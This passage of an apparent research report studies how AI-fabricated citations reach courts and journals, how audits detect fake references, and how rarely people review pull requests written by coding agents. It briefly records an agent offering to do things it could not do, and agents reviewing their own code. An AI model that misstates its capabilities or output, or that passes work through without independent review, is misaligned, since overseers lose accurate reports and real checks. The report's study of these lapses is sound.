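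Joe and Kula did not read the brief, so its polish cannot have misled them. They relied on Seth to research, review and finalise it. They also argued that they had no reason to suspect AI use because their firm banned it, but the ban did not apply to Seth, who worked elsewhere. Robinson replied that they could have avoided the risk simply by not signing. The volunteer's dilemma would lead us to expect some diffusion of responsibility like this among five signers, but these lawyers had assigned the job to Seth, who made the errors.

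Doell handled the text and could have looked up the cases, but he was an associate editing the work of a co-counsel with three decades of experience. Robinson recognised a "difficult power differential" and wrote that his superiors had put him in an untenable position, but she still found that he had violated the rule. Courtesy alone does not explain why he didn't check the cases, since he could have done so privately. In his declaration, he put more weight on the limits of his task, saying that nobody expected a substantive review from him.

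All five lawyers stressed that they had not acted in bad faith. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas held that this did not settle the matter, because a signer cannot delegate the duty to make a reasonable inquiry. Robinson quoted a 2025 Wyoming decision in writing that "blind reliance" on another lawyer can violate Rule 11. Making no inquiry at all is unreasonable, even if the other lawyer is experienced.

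The fines are a poor measure of how much each man trusted the others. Cooper paid a third of what Joe and Kula paid, partly because he had at least read the filings, but also because he admitted his duty, showed remorse and described how his firm had changed its procedures. He had also barred himself from sponsoring out-of-state lawyers for a year. Joe and Kula accepted no responsibility. Robinson was also sceptical of Seth's remorse. Seth had claimed that he wrote about 95% of the brief himself, but she found that everything in it except generic references to the legal standard either came from ChatGPT or cited no authority.

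### Assurances and long relationships

Asking the author whether the work is correct does not verify it. In *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSpot.com Inc*, a trademark case in Philadelphia, Judge Mark Kearney (2026) records that the supervising lawyer, who practised in New York, gave the research to a new law clerk, a recent graduate. She told the clerk to "double confirm" the citations, and the clerk assured her that this had been done. The clerk had used AI research tools sold by LexisNexis, and the motion contained at least eight false or misleading citations.

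The supervisor argued that it was reasonable to assume a graduate of a nationally recognised law school would know not to use AI recklessly. She also complained that the deadline was three business days, including Halloween and Election Day. Kearney rejected both arguments, noting that the dispute had begun months earlier. His answer shows that she could have avoided the rush, though the rush may still have affected what she checked.

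Her local counsel had signed without reading the cases. Kearney wrote that local counsel is "not a rubber stamp", but did not fine him, because he had accepted responsibility and taken a course on AI. The supervisor had to pay $4,000. She had dismissed the clerk, and Kearney thought she should have trained the clerk and reconsidered her own supervision.

Kearney also summarises *N.Z. v. Fenix*, a California case from December 2025 that offers stronger evidence that trust can lead lawyers to skip a check. The firm that signed the filing normally proofread and checked sections written by other firms, but skipped this step because of "the close relationship, long history" and the drafter's role on the project. Since the firm already had the procedure, the omission can't readily be explained by ignorance or an unclear duty, although time pressure might have contributed. The court fined the drafter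 $3,000 and imposed a $10,000 fine on the co-counsel who signed. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, the Wyoming case that Robinson quoted, a supervising lawyer had also relied on the drafter's reputation and experience, but there the drafter paid $3,000 and the two other signers paid $1,000 each.

Some local counsel do not check even after a warning. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports that in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, the court found that local counsel had wilfully failed to "meaningfully participate" despite an earlier reminder. The court ordered local counsel to pay 15% of the opponents' costs for the affected briefing, or more than $14,000. A lawyer who has been specifically reminded of a duty has a weak excuse in saying that it was unclear.

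### False cases from opponents, clients and search results

ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* describes how false citations passed from one side to the other in *Torres Campos v. Munoz*, a California dispute between former partners over a dog called Kyra. Munoz's lawyer cited two nonexistent cases in a letter refusing shared custody. Torres's lawyer replied without noticing, then cited the same cases as if they were real in a proposed order, which the trial court adopted. The order denied the request of Torres, whose own lawyer had drafted it.

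One of the cases, *Marriage of Twigg*, did not exist but appeared in a Reddit article about pet custody. According to passages of the opinion quoted in Techdirt's *A Reddit Post, An AI Hallucination, And Two Lawyers*, Munoz's lawyer later supplied further publication details and a decision date that were not in the article. These additions made the citation more convincing, but the lawyer never explained where they came from.

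AALRR's *A Plaintiff, a Defendant, and a Judge Walk Into an AI Trap* recounts that Torres first complained of "invented case law" in his second motion to reinstate his appeal. In March 2026 the appeals court agreed that the trial court should not have relied on the cases, but held that Torres had forfeited the point because his lawyer had submitted the order without verifying the cases. Justia's *Animal / Dog Law Opinion Summaries* reports that Munoz's lawyer received a $5,000 sanction for knowingly and repeatedly submitting fictitious citations.

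The opposing lawyer had a motive to look for faults and no reason for loyalty, but may have left the citations unchecked because of a default assumption that cited cases exist, haste, or a wish to save the client money. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that lawyers may once have double-checked an opponent's citations only when something about them seemed off. Courts increasingly criticise lawyers who don't check them.

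Another California case is hard to explain by any presumption of good faith, because someone had already checked the citations. In *H.C. v. Contreras*, which an appeals court decided in May 2026, a father's lawyer submitted fictitious case law in a dispute over a protective order. Reason's *California Judge "Cited and Relied on a Fictitious Case" Submitted by Lawyer* reports that the opposing lawyer quickly pointed out the errors, but the trial judge still relied on a fictitious case.

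In the English case *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, the claimant did legal research using AI tools among other sources, and his solicitor relied on the results without checking them. Of the 45 authorities they put before the High Court, 18 did not exist. In June 2025 the court found it extraordinary that a lawyer should rely on his client for the accuracy of legal research, rather than the reverse, and referred the solicitor to his regulator. The solicitor may have presumed that his client was honest and careful, but he had no professional basis for presuming that the client was competent at legal research.

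Fake citations were still reaching English courts in autumn 2026. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026), a blog post from November, quotes a Guardian report that a senior crown prosecutor had cited an imaginary precedent in the High Court. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI response to an internet search. Two senior judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory". The quoted passage does not mention a colleague who reviewed the work. If the reference came from a search result, trust in the tool explains the error more directly than trust in another lawyer.

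### Rulings and a report that went out unchecked

Judges also sign work that other people have drafted. In July 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers in the cases pointed out serious errors, including invented quotations. In letters to Senator Chuck Grassley that October, Neals explained that an intern in his chambers had used ChatGPT against his policy, and Wingate explained that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity. Both said their rulings had gone out before the usual review was complete.

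On that account, the false material got through because no full review took place. That points to a fault in procedure, although a judge who releases a draft early may also be relying on the person who prepared it. The letters were not sworn testimony, and an early release is a less embarrassing explanation than a careful reading that missed the errors.

The consulting firm Deloitte had similar trouble outside the courts. In 2025 it delivered a report to the Australian government on a computer system that enforces the conditions for welfare payments. The report cited academic works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors after publication. One reference credited a law professor at his university with a book outside her field, and he knew enough to find it suspicious.

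Deloitte issued a corrected version of the report that disclosed the use of a generative AI model, and agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000. Neither the firm nor the department that commissioned the report had caught the errors. The case shows that the problem extends beyond legal filings, but it reveals little about the cause because there are no sworn accounts of who read the draft and why they approved it.

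### Who found the errors

| Case | Who found the false material | When |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata* | Opposing lawyers | Two weeks after filing |
| *Lacey* | The special master | The day of filing |
| *Lexos* | Opposing lawyers | In their reply; the judge noticed months later |
| *Lifetime Well* | The judge's staff, and opposing lawyers for one quotation | Before the ruling |
| *Torres Campos* | The side that had lost | After the court had adopted the false cases |
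| *Contreras* | Opposing lawyers | Before the ruling, which relied on a false case anyway |
| *Al-Haroun* | The court | While the case was under way |
| Neals and Wingate | Lawyers in the two cases | After the rulings appeared |
| Deloitte | An outside academic | After publication |

No colleague of the author appears in the table. A false citation that a colleague removes before filing never reaches a court, so their absence doesn't show that colleagues are worse at finding errors. We know of Cooper's earlier correction only because he mentioned it while explaining why he had missed the later errors.

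The people who found the errors generally had their own reasons to read the sources. An opponent wants to answer the argument, and a judge may have to rely on it. In *Lacey*, Wilner wanted to read the cases because they seemed helpful, not because he suspected the lawyers, and he discovered the problem when he tried to open them. A colleague who edits for style has no comparable reason to look up the sources.

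Even so, opponents are an unreliable safeguard. In *Lifetime Well* they flagged one false quotation in a motion with at least eight defective citations. In *Lexos* they supplied a table of the errors, but the judge did not learn of it for months because nothing in the court's list of filings mentioned an allegation of misconduct.

### What the count includes and leaves out

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains the main public database of these cases. It covers decisions from many countries in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. In the latest exact count, on 12 October 2026, the legal data company Vaquill found 2,184 cases, of which 1,492 were in the United States. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that the total was still above 2,000 by mid-November and that most of the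 cases involved people without a lawyer.

The number has roughly tripled since the end of 2025, when Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave an estimate of 712. Lee (2026) reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that a separate British list kept by a barrister reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

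Neither list gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings contain AI-generated research or how many false citations go unnoticed. The count may be growing because of more use of AI, more careful judges, better tools for finding false citations, or a greater willingness to write about them. Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers that Vaquill counted, the database marks only 116 as leading to a professional sanction.

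Many of these cases involved no reviewer who could have trusted a colleague. People representing themselves account for 885 of the 1,492 US entries, or 59%. Many of the lawyers also work alone. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* covers 114 US cases involving lawyers up to October 2025. Half of the 129 firms and government offices in those cases were solo practices, and 90% were solo practices or firms of 2 to 25 lawyers.

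If those proportions still held a year later, only about one US entry in five would involve a lawyer from an office with at least one other lawyer. This estimate is rough because it applies an older count of firms to a newer count of cases, and it doesn't account for trust between firms. Seth's practice, for example, had only him and a paralegal, but four outside lawyers signed his brief.

These explanations are biased, because lawyers facing a sanction have good reason to describe a lapse as misplaced confidence in a respected colleague, especially where the judge must find bad faith to impose one. Admissions that make the speaker look worse deserve more weight. Joe and Kula gained nothing by swearing that they had never opened the briefs, nor did the firm in *Fenix* by revealing that it had skipped its own procedure.

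Sanction orders also lack a comparison group, since no court asks for a declaration when the citations are real. If nine in ten lawyers signed their colleagues' briefs without opening the cited cases, about nine in ten signers of defective briefs would describe that habit under oath, even if opening the cases would have made no difference. Here it would have made a difference, because a proper search would have revealed that the decisions did not exist. But the orders cannot show whether lawyers who trust their colleagues miss more errors than lawyers who are merely busy.

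## Audits of published papers that passed peer review

An audit searches the references of all the papers that a conference or journal accepted for errors that nobody had reported. It can therefore estimate how often hallucinated citations get past referees, which a sanction order cannot do because it starts from an error somebody has already found. Several research teams published such audits in 2026. Their estimates for the same conference differ by as much as a factor of ten, largely because the teams defined fake citations differently and confirmed them in different ways.

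### How RefChecker searches a bibliography

In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) examined the final versions of papers accepted at three large machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) and at USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference. They counted a reference as hallucinated only if the work did not exist or its author list was substantially wrong. They did not count a wrong year, a wrong venue or a small variation in a name, because people made such mistakes long before chatbots.

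Their program is called RefChecker. Russinovich, in *RefChecker*, the program's documentation, describes these steps:

1. The program extracts each reference and looks it up in five bibliographic databases.
2. It flags a reference if no database contains it, if its web link is broken or leads elsewhere, or if its identifier belongs to a different paper. It also flags a reference with three or more authors if fewer than 60% of them match a known paper.
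3. A language model searches the web for each flagged reference. It has to find a page devoted to the work itself, because a mention in another paper's reference list might be a copy of the same fake.
4. If the model finds a probable source, the program compares the title, authors and year again. A reference that still differs in substance remains an error.
5. The program rates each flagged reference as a likely, uncertain or unlikely fabrication.

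Usually less than 1% of references failed this test, but roughly one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security in 2025 contained at least two likely fake references. Both figures can be true because papers cite many works. If each paper cites 40, twenty papers cite 800, and two fakes are 0.25% of that total. Russinovich and colleagues also found likely fakes in award-winning papers, and some papers had five or more.

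### Three counts of fakes at NeurIPS

An earlier count came from GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-generated text and false citations. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers and listed 100 fake citations in 53 of them. They looked for errors that are common in AI output but rare in human writing, such as an invented title, a blend of two real papers, or an initial expanded into the wrong first name.

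*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) was a larger audit, covering 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers from eight machine learning and security conferences between 2020 and 2025. The software compared only titles and flagged a citation when it found no title that was at least 90% similar. Sixteen research assistants then checked each flagged citation at least twice, over about a month.

| Audit | NeurIPS papers | What counted | Who or what confirmed it | Share of papers |
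|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russinovich and colleagues | 2025 | Work does not exist, or authors substantially wrong | Software with a web search | About 5% with two or more |
| Shmatko and colleagues | 2025 | Errors typical of AI output | A human expert, after a software scan | 1.1% with one or more |
| Xu and colleagues | 2020–2025 | Untraceable work, or seriously wrong details | At least two human checks, after a software scan | 1.5% with one or more |

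The gap between the first two rows is wider than it looks, because the first row leaves out papers with a single fake. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) reports how many fakes each paper on GPTZero's list contained. Those figures imply that 24 to 30 papers, or about 0.5% to 0.6% of the papers scanned, had two or more. RefChecker's figure is therefore eight to ten times higher on the same measure.

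Part of the explanation is that GPTZero said it had found hundreds of fakes but published only 100, all confirmed by a person. RefChecker's figure includes every citation that the software judged likely to be fake, so it depends on how well the software handles doubtful cases. False alarms are common at the flagging stage. Of the 2,530 citations that Xu and colleagues' software flagged, only 739 were wrong, while 1,301 were valid and 490 pointed to websites and other non-academic sources. RefChecker's web search should clear many such cases, but probably not all.

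Results also depend on what each audit counts as an error. A check that compares only titles will pass a citation with a real title and invented authors. Xu and colleagues found only 11 USENIX Security papers with an invalid citation in six years. At RefChecker's rate of one in twenty, the 438 papers they collected for 2025 alone would include about 22. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for citation checkers, notes that these tools often focus on different kinds of error and that many are released without a shared evaluation. GPTZero's 1% is best read as a minimum, and RefChecker's one in twenty as a less certain estimate of the full extent.

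Audits in neighbouring fields agree that fake references are a recent problem. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found about 300 affected papers at language-processing conferences, half of them at EMNLP 2025. In computing education research, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found that most suspicious references were ordinary mistakes or valid variants, but manual checking confirmed 30 fakes in 14 papers, all from 2025 and 2026. At the field's SIGCSE conference in 2026, 2.3% of papers had at least one fake reference. Auditors can also make mistakes. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), an audit of AI survey papers, re-examined its results after a reader questioned the first version.

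### What makes a fake look right

Ansari sorted GPTZero's 100 fakes by their most obvious fault.

| Type | Number | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | 66 | Nothing in the reference matches a real work |
| Partial attribute corruption | 27 | Real and invented details are mixed, such as a real title with the wrong authors |
| Identifier hijacking | 4 | A working identifier leads to a different paper |
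| Placeholder | 2 | The model left a blank unfilled, such as "Firstname Lastname" |
| Semantic hallucination | 1 | A plausible title in the right field belongs to no real paper |

Ansari also recorded a secondary fault for each fake citation. In 63 cases this was a title that sounded right for the field, and in 29 it was an identifier that belonged to something else. Fakes like these would pass three quick checks that a busy referee might make: whether the title suits the subject, whether the link works, and whether the names are familiar. One would pass the check on names because it credited a real study of click prediction to Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba, well-known researchers who had written a different paper.

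This explanation is reasonable, but Ansari inferred it from the citations and did not ask any referees. One person did all the coding. The sample contains no fakes that referees caught, so it cannot show that the ones they missed were more convincing. The coding scheme also required a primary and a secondary category for each fake, which guaranteed the result Ansari stresses, that every fake combined at least two faults.

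*Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports that a reference checker flagged 94 of 100 confirmed fake references in NeurIPS papers, mostly because the named authors matched no real paper. This suggests that searching for the title and comparing the authors would have exposed most of the fakes. The test included no genuine references, so it did not measure how often the checker flags real ones.

A few of the faulty citations could be spotted without a search. The published papers cited works by "John Smith and Jane Doe" and by "Firstname Lastname and Others", with a note that the link was still "to be updated". A presumption of good faith does not explain why a referee would read those words and carry on. David Cooper, the local counsel in *Lexos*, presumed that his colleagues had been diligent but still corrected a visibly incomplete citation. More likely, nobody read these entries.

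Checking a few references would often have missed the fakes, because most affected papers contain only one or two. If one reference in 40 is fake, a referee who checks five at random has a 12.5% chance of finding it. If three referees each do this independently, there is a 33% chance that at least one of them will find it.

Some false references also come from sources that an honest author would trust. Xu and colleagues found sixteen papers that gave the same wrong title for the AugMix paper. The error probably came from the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that many conferences use to handle submissions. Ansari traced another false reference to an error in an early version of a preprint. Later versions corrected the error, but Ansari suggests that a language model had learned it from the early one.

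### Biomedical papers and preprints

In medicine, a false reference can lend support to a treatment. Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University published an audit in *The Lancet*, which CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) summarises. They searched 2.5 million papers published between January 2023 and February 2026 and held in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. They counted a reference as fabricated if its title appeared in none of four databases, including Google Scholar. Of the references they labelled fabricated, 91% really were.

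The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025, and to 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. In one 2025 paper on a urinary surgery technique, 60% of the 30 references that the team could check were false. The false references fitted the paper's narrow topic and named real urologists. Chatbots may not explain the whole increase, since the team also found signs of paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts.

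In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) conducted a broader audit of 111 million references. It covered a sample from PubMed Central and three preprint servers, where authors post papers before peer review: arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law). They searched for every title in large databases and then in Google Scholar. Some real works always fail to match, so they used the failure rate from before chatbots as a baseline and counted only the excess as hallucinated. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN.

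That is about one reference in 370 for PubMed Central. The *Lancet* audit found only about one in 24,000, although its period began before most of the increase. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), which compares the two, explains that the *Lancet* team verified only references with a DOI or a PubMed number. The team would have missed any fake without one of these permanent identifiers. Zhao and colleagues could detect those fakes, but their method estimates a total and cannot identify with certainty which references are false. It would also overestimate the problem if authors had begun citing more real works that the databases do not index.

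Zhao and colleagues also tested whether journals correct fake references. They took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with references they could not match and found the published version of each in PubMed Central. Of the hallucinated references in the preprints, 85.3% remained after refereeing, copy-editing and the authors' own revisions. The true share of fakes removed may be somewhat higher than the roughly 15% this implies, because some of the remaining references may be real but obscure works that nobody had reason to delete.

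The rate of hallucinated references was markedly lower in the top tenth of journals by impact and markedly higher in the bottom tenth, but there was no steady trend between them.

In an extreme case reported by Retraction Watch (2026), a librarian checked an article on mental health after bowel surgery in a Springer Nature journal and found that 12 of its 14 references did not exist. The author called the list a submission error and sent a replacement, which contained more nonexistent sources. The librarian was shocked because the article had "presumably" gone through peer or editorial review. Readers presume that referees were diligent, much as referees presume that authors were. The failure is hard to blame on the length of the list, since a referee who checked two of the original references at random would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one fake.

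### Does a false reference discredit the paper?

*NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026) printed in full the NeurIPS board's response to GPTZero's findings. The board said that incorrect references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content, and suggested that an author might have described a real work to a language model and asked for a formatted reference. This happened with one paper on GPTZero's list, whose authors replied that something had gone wrong in generating the reference and named the work they had meant. The printed reference had the right first author but the wrong title and year.

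*A controversial proposal for hallucinated references* goes further, calling many references perfunctory and urging conferences and journals to stop requiring so many. It notes that Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity cites nothing. On this view, a false entry in a list kept mainly for show does little harm to the science, and referees' time is better spent on the method and results.

Critics answer that references are part of a paper's evidence. Jessica, in *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, argues that conferences should treat a hallucinated reference as they would an invented experimental result. Authors cite earlier work to support their claims, so in her view tolerating false references means tolerating some invented evidence. She accepts that honest authors can make this mistake. Just before a deadline, a friend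 of hers gave a model a correct list of references to reformat, and it added a nonexistent paper with the friend as an author. But she argues that machine learning researchers know what these models do, so those who leave no time to check show that accuracy is not a priority. In a medical journal article, *Did you cite your sources?*, Cohen and Yagel (2026) similarly argue that false references call the basis and validity of the work into question.

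Gelman wrote in the comments that a copy editor had once introduced a major error into the second sentence of one of his most influential papers, and that he and his coauthor had missed it. But he also asked why authors would include references that do not matter.

The audits offer some evidence on whether papers with false references tend to have other weaknesses. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, the rate of hallucinated references in them was 2.2%, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts, even though moderators do not systematically check references. False references and other weaknesses therefore tend to occur together. But 78.8% of the false references were in manuscripts that the moderators accepted, and RefChecker found likely fakes in prize-winning papers.

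A false reference is therefore good evidence against the presumption of diligence, because at least one author passed on a source without checking the final text. It is weaker evidence that the results are wrong, and even weaker evidence that the author meant to deceive. It would justify a closer look at the rest of the paper, as the first two false citations in *Lacey* did.

### Trust, workload or somebody else's job

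An audit shows what passed review, but not what the referees were thinking. *HalluCitation Matters* mentions time limits and heavy workloads as reasons false references pass, but says a thorough analysis is not yet possible because review records are closed. Xu and colleagues also blame workload, along with a "presumption of good faith" under which referees assume that authors have read what they cite. In this report's terms, that assumption is mostly a presumption of diligence.

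Xu and colleagues also surveyed 94 researchers, of whom 30 answered questions about their own refereeing. Seven said they checked the reference list carefully, 18 skimmed it and five did not look at it. Twenty-four had never suspected a submission of containing fake references. When asked what they looked for in the list, they chose missing related work 28 times and the existence of the cited papers only 10 times, which suggests that many assumed the listed papers were real.

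These answers could equally reflect a presumption of diligence or a narrow view of the referee's job. Of all 94 respondents, 86 said that authors were primarily responsible for making sure references are real, and only three said reviewers were. In a commentary on the *Lancet* audit, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara likewise called on authors to take responsibility for the whole manuscript, including its references. The survey was small and relied on self-reports.

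According to the NeurIPS board, the conference told its 2025 reviewers to flag hallucinations, yet at least 100 fake references still got through. If unclear duties were the main cause, the instruction should have helped. But it did not require reviewers to search for fakes, so they could follow it without opening a single reference. Nobody knows how many fakes reviewers caught because of the instruction.

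These conferences also hide authors' names from referees, so trust in a particular colleague, like LoDuca's trust in Schwartz, can't explain much, and any trust must be in researchers in general. Gelman described a similar trust as a reader when he compared screening every paper for fakes with checking every $10 bill for forgery. He wanted to read published papers without screening them.

Referees have a heavy workload. NeurIPS received 12,343 valid submissions in 2023 and 21,575 in 2025. The papers that Xu and colleagues studied cited 39 works on average, so a referee who spent one minute on each reference would need 39 minutes per paper. If submissions resemble the accepted papers, referees would spend about 60 hours checking references for every affected paper at GPTZero's rate, or 13 hours if one paper in twenty is affected. A referee could reasonably spend that time on the experiments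 instead.

Workload explains the trend over time less well. The eight conferences in Xu and colleagues' audit accepted twice as many papers in 2024 as in 2020, but the share with an invalid citation stayed between 0.76% and 0.98% over that period, then jumped to 1.61% in 2025. If growing workload were the main cause, we would expect a gradual rise. The pattern looks more like a long-standing habit of not checking references, which did limited damage until AI tools began supplying more false ones. The comparison is rough because conferences recruit more referees as they grow, and the number of accepted papers does not measure each referee's load.

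Zhao and colleagues found the highest rates of hallucinated citations among solo authors and small teams. The volunteer's dilemma therefore also explains authors' behavior poorly, since large teams should have higher rates if coauthors leave the checking to one another. Authors who cited hallucinated works also tended to have published less before, so inexperience may account for part of the difference.

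Lack of time may excuse individual referees, but it is a weaker excuse for the conferences. In one large scan, RefChecker cost about $0.04 per paper. At that price, screening all 21,575 submissions to NeurIPS in 2025 would have cost about $860, plus the time people would have needed to check whatever it flagged.

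## What code repositories record about the review of AI-written changes

Code platforms record review in more detail than published papers, which don't show what references a referee opened. For every public pull request, GitHub stores who opened it, who commented, what they wrote and which account merged it, whether or not anything later went wrong. Researchers can therefore count how often people comment on AI-written changes and compare that with the rate for human-written changes to the same projects.

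### Most agent-written requests drew no review

A coding agent is an AI program that can write a change and submit it as a pull request. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by five agents: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. All the requests were in public projects with at least 100 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. They found no recorded review for 61% of the requests. People alone reviewed about a tenth of the rest.

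Projects differ a great deal in how they work, so the team also compared agent-written and human-written requests in projects that had both.

| | Agent-written, all projects | Agent-written, shared projects | Human-written, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| Reviewed requests: AI only | 59% | 58% | 53% |
| Reviewed requests: people and AI | 31% | 34% | 22% |
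| Reviewed requests: people only | 10% | 8% | 25% |
| All requests: a person took part | 16% | 30% | 31% |

In the shared projects, agent-written requests went unreviewed slightly less often than human-written ones, and people took part in almost the same share of both. People were much less likely to be the only reviewers of agent-written requests, because an AI tool usually commented too. The figures imply that 74% of agent-written requests in the other projects went unreviewed, so the 61% depends heavily on which projects one includes.

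### What counted as a review

Duma and colleagues sorted people's comments with fixed text-matching rules. A comment that names an AI tool and gives it a command, such as "@coderabbit fix lint failure", counts as steering an agent. Commands to testing software and that software's standard messages count as automation. Everything else a person writes counts as human review, including "lgtm", short for "looks good to me". The team first tried to separate such remarks from substantive criticism, but merged the two groups because the people labelling the comments often disagreed. The rules were right 96.5% of the time in a hand check of 800 comments, but the check did not measure how thorough the comments were.

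By this measure, 94% of people's comments on human-written requests in the shared projects counted as human review, against 66% on agent-written ones. Most of the difference came from comments that gave instructions to agents. There were about 0.74 human review comments per human-written request and 0.43 per agent-written one. People took part equally often in both kinds of request but wrote about 40% fewer review comments per request on the agents' work, and some of those comments may have said only "lgtm".

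The count probably misses some reviews as well. A reviewer on GitHub can approve a change without writing anything, and Duma and colleagues acknowledge that such an approval would appear in their data as no review. *AIDev* (2026), which describes the dataset they used, lists 39,122 discussion comments separately from 28,875 formal verdicts and 19,450 comments on particular lines. Duma and colleagues' total is also 39,122, which suggests that they counted only the discussion comments. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) used all three kinds of record, removed bots and empty entries, and found written feedback on 7,408 (22%) of the same 33,596 requests, whereas Duma and colleagues found a person taking part in 16%.

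### Longer conversations about agents' code

When people do comment on an agent's code, the conversation tends to run longer than it does for human-written code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) studied 278,790 conversations about particular lines of code in 300 projects. The 116,874 that people started about human-written code averaged 1.76 comments. The 6,519 they started about agent-written code averaged 11.8% more, or about 1.97.

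This is compatible with Duma and colleagues' findings, since a request that someone merges without comment contributes no conversation. A longer exchange is also weak evidence of closer reading, because the agent's replies add to its length. In one conversation, an agent offered to do things it could not, such as create pull requests, and the reviewer wrote again to complain.

Human reviewers opened 31% of their conversations about human-written code with a request for clarification, compared with 17% of those about agent-written code. Some reviewers may have assigned the agent its task and so already known what the change was for. Others may phrase a criticism as a question to spare a colleague's feelings, as Brown and Levinson's theory of politeness would predict, but tell an agent directly what to fix.

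Reviews by AI tools may offer little independent checking. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which an AI reviewed agent-written code, and in 94% of them the agent reviewed its own work. AI reviews also come quickly, so a person who looks later may assume that the checking is done. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam, 2026) reports a median wait of 1.2 minutes when one company's product reviewed the work of another's.

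### Milder comments and repeated code

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, compared the tone of people's comments with the quality of the code. They used a language model to classify comments on 3,858 pull requests to popular Python projects as neutral or as one of six emotions. Most were neutral. Comments on agent-written requests were more often neutral, joyful or sad, while those on human-written requests more often showed disgust, anger, fear or surprise.

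For quality, the team looked at redundancy, meaning new code that does the same job as a function the project already has. They used a model to turn each function into a list of numbers representing what it does, so that functions with similar purposes get similar lists. Each request then received a score:

redundancy = highest similarity between any new function and any existing function

Agent-written requests averaged 0.29 and human-written ones 0.15, where 1 means a near-perfect match. Simpler measures, such as the number of lines added, hardly differed between the two.

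Huang and colleagues infer that reviewers miss redundant code because it looks plausible and passes its tests, so they do not search the project for something similar. This resembles the partner who improves a brief without reading the cases it cites, but the evidence is indirect. The redundancy scores come from 617 requests to a single project, crewAI, and the team did not test whether reviewers were kinder to the redundant requests in particular. The emotion model was trained on general English and may misread technical remarks. A developer giving an agent routine commands also has little reason to sound angry, which could explain part of the milder tone.

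### Descriptions and responses

An agent normally writes a description of its change. Watanabe and colleagues compared the five agents' descriptions with how people responded to them.

| Agent | Description | Comments per request | Merged | Median time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | Many headings and lists | 0.2 | 83% | About 1 minute |
| Cursor | Mostly plain text, polite | 0.8 | 65% | 54 minutes |
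| Claude Code | Long, with emojis | 2.0 | 59% | 2 hours |
| Devin | Titles follow the standard format | 1.4 | 54% | 9 hours |
| GitHub Copilot | Long, with much quoted code | 3.3 | 43% | 13 hours |

Watanabe and colleagues found that requests with more structured descriptions got faster responses and decisions. A clear layout might help reviewers, or it might reassure those who take polish as a sign of care. But the study compares only five agents, each with its own style, and the agents also do different work. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) suggests that developers may give Codex simpler, better-defined tasks.

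Polite descriptions did not seem to bring kinder replies. Cursor's descriptions were notably polite, yet its pull requests received the highest share of negative comments. Watanabe and colleagues caution that these comments are often about presentation, and developers still merged about two-thirds of Cursor's pull requests.

### Developers who merge their own agents' work

One minute is hardly long enough for a colleague to notice a request, let alone read it. More likely, the developer who gave Codex the task also merged the result, perhaps after reading it in another window. This affects the overall figures because Codex produced 21,799 of the 33,596 requests, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026). *The Quiet Contributions* (Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) found 4,762 agent-written requests to popular Python projects that developers had merged or closed without comment.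 Codex had written 4,557 of them, and developers merged 96% of those. The 61% figure is therefore probably due in large part to how people used Codex in 2025.

More recent data show the same habit with another agent. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) covers 2,019 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code in the summer of 2026. The developers merged 95% of the pull requests themselves, and 90% had no approval from any other account.

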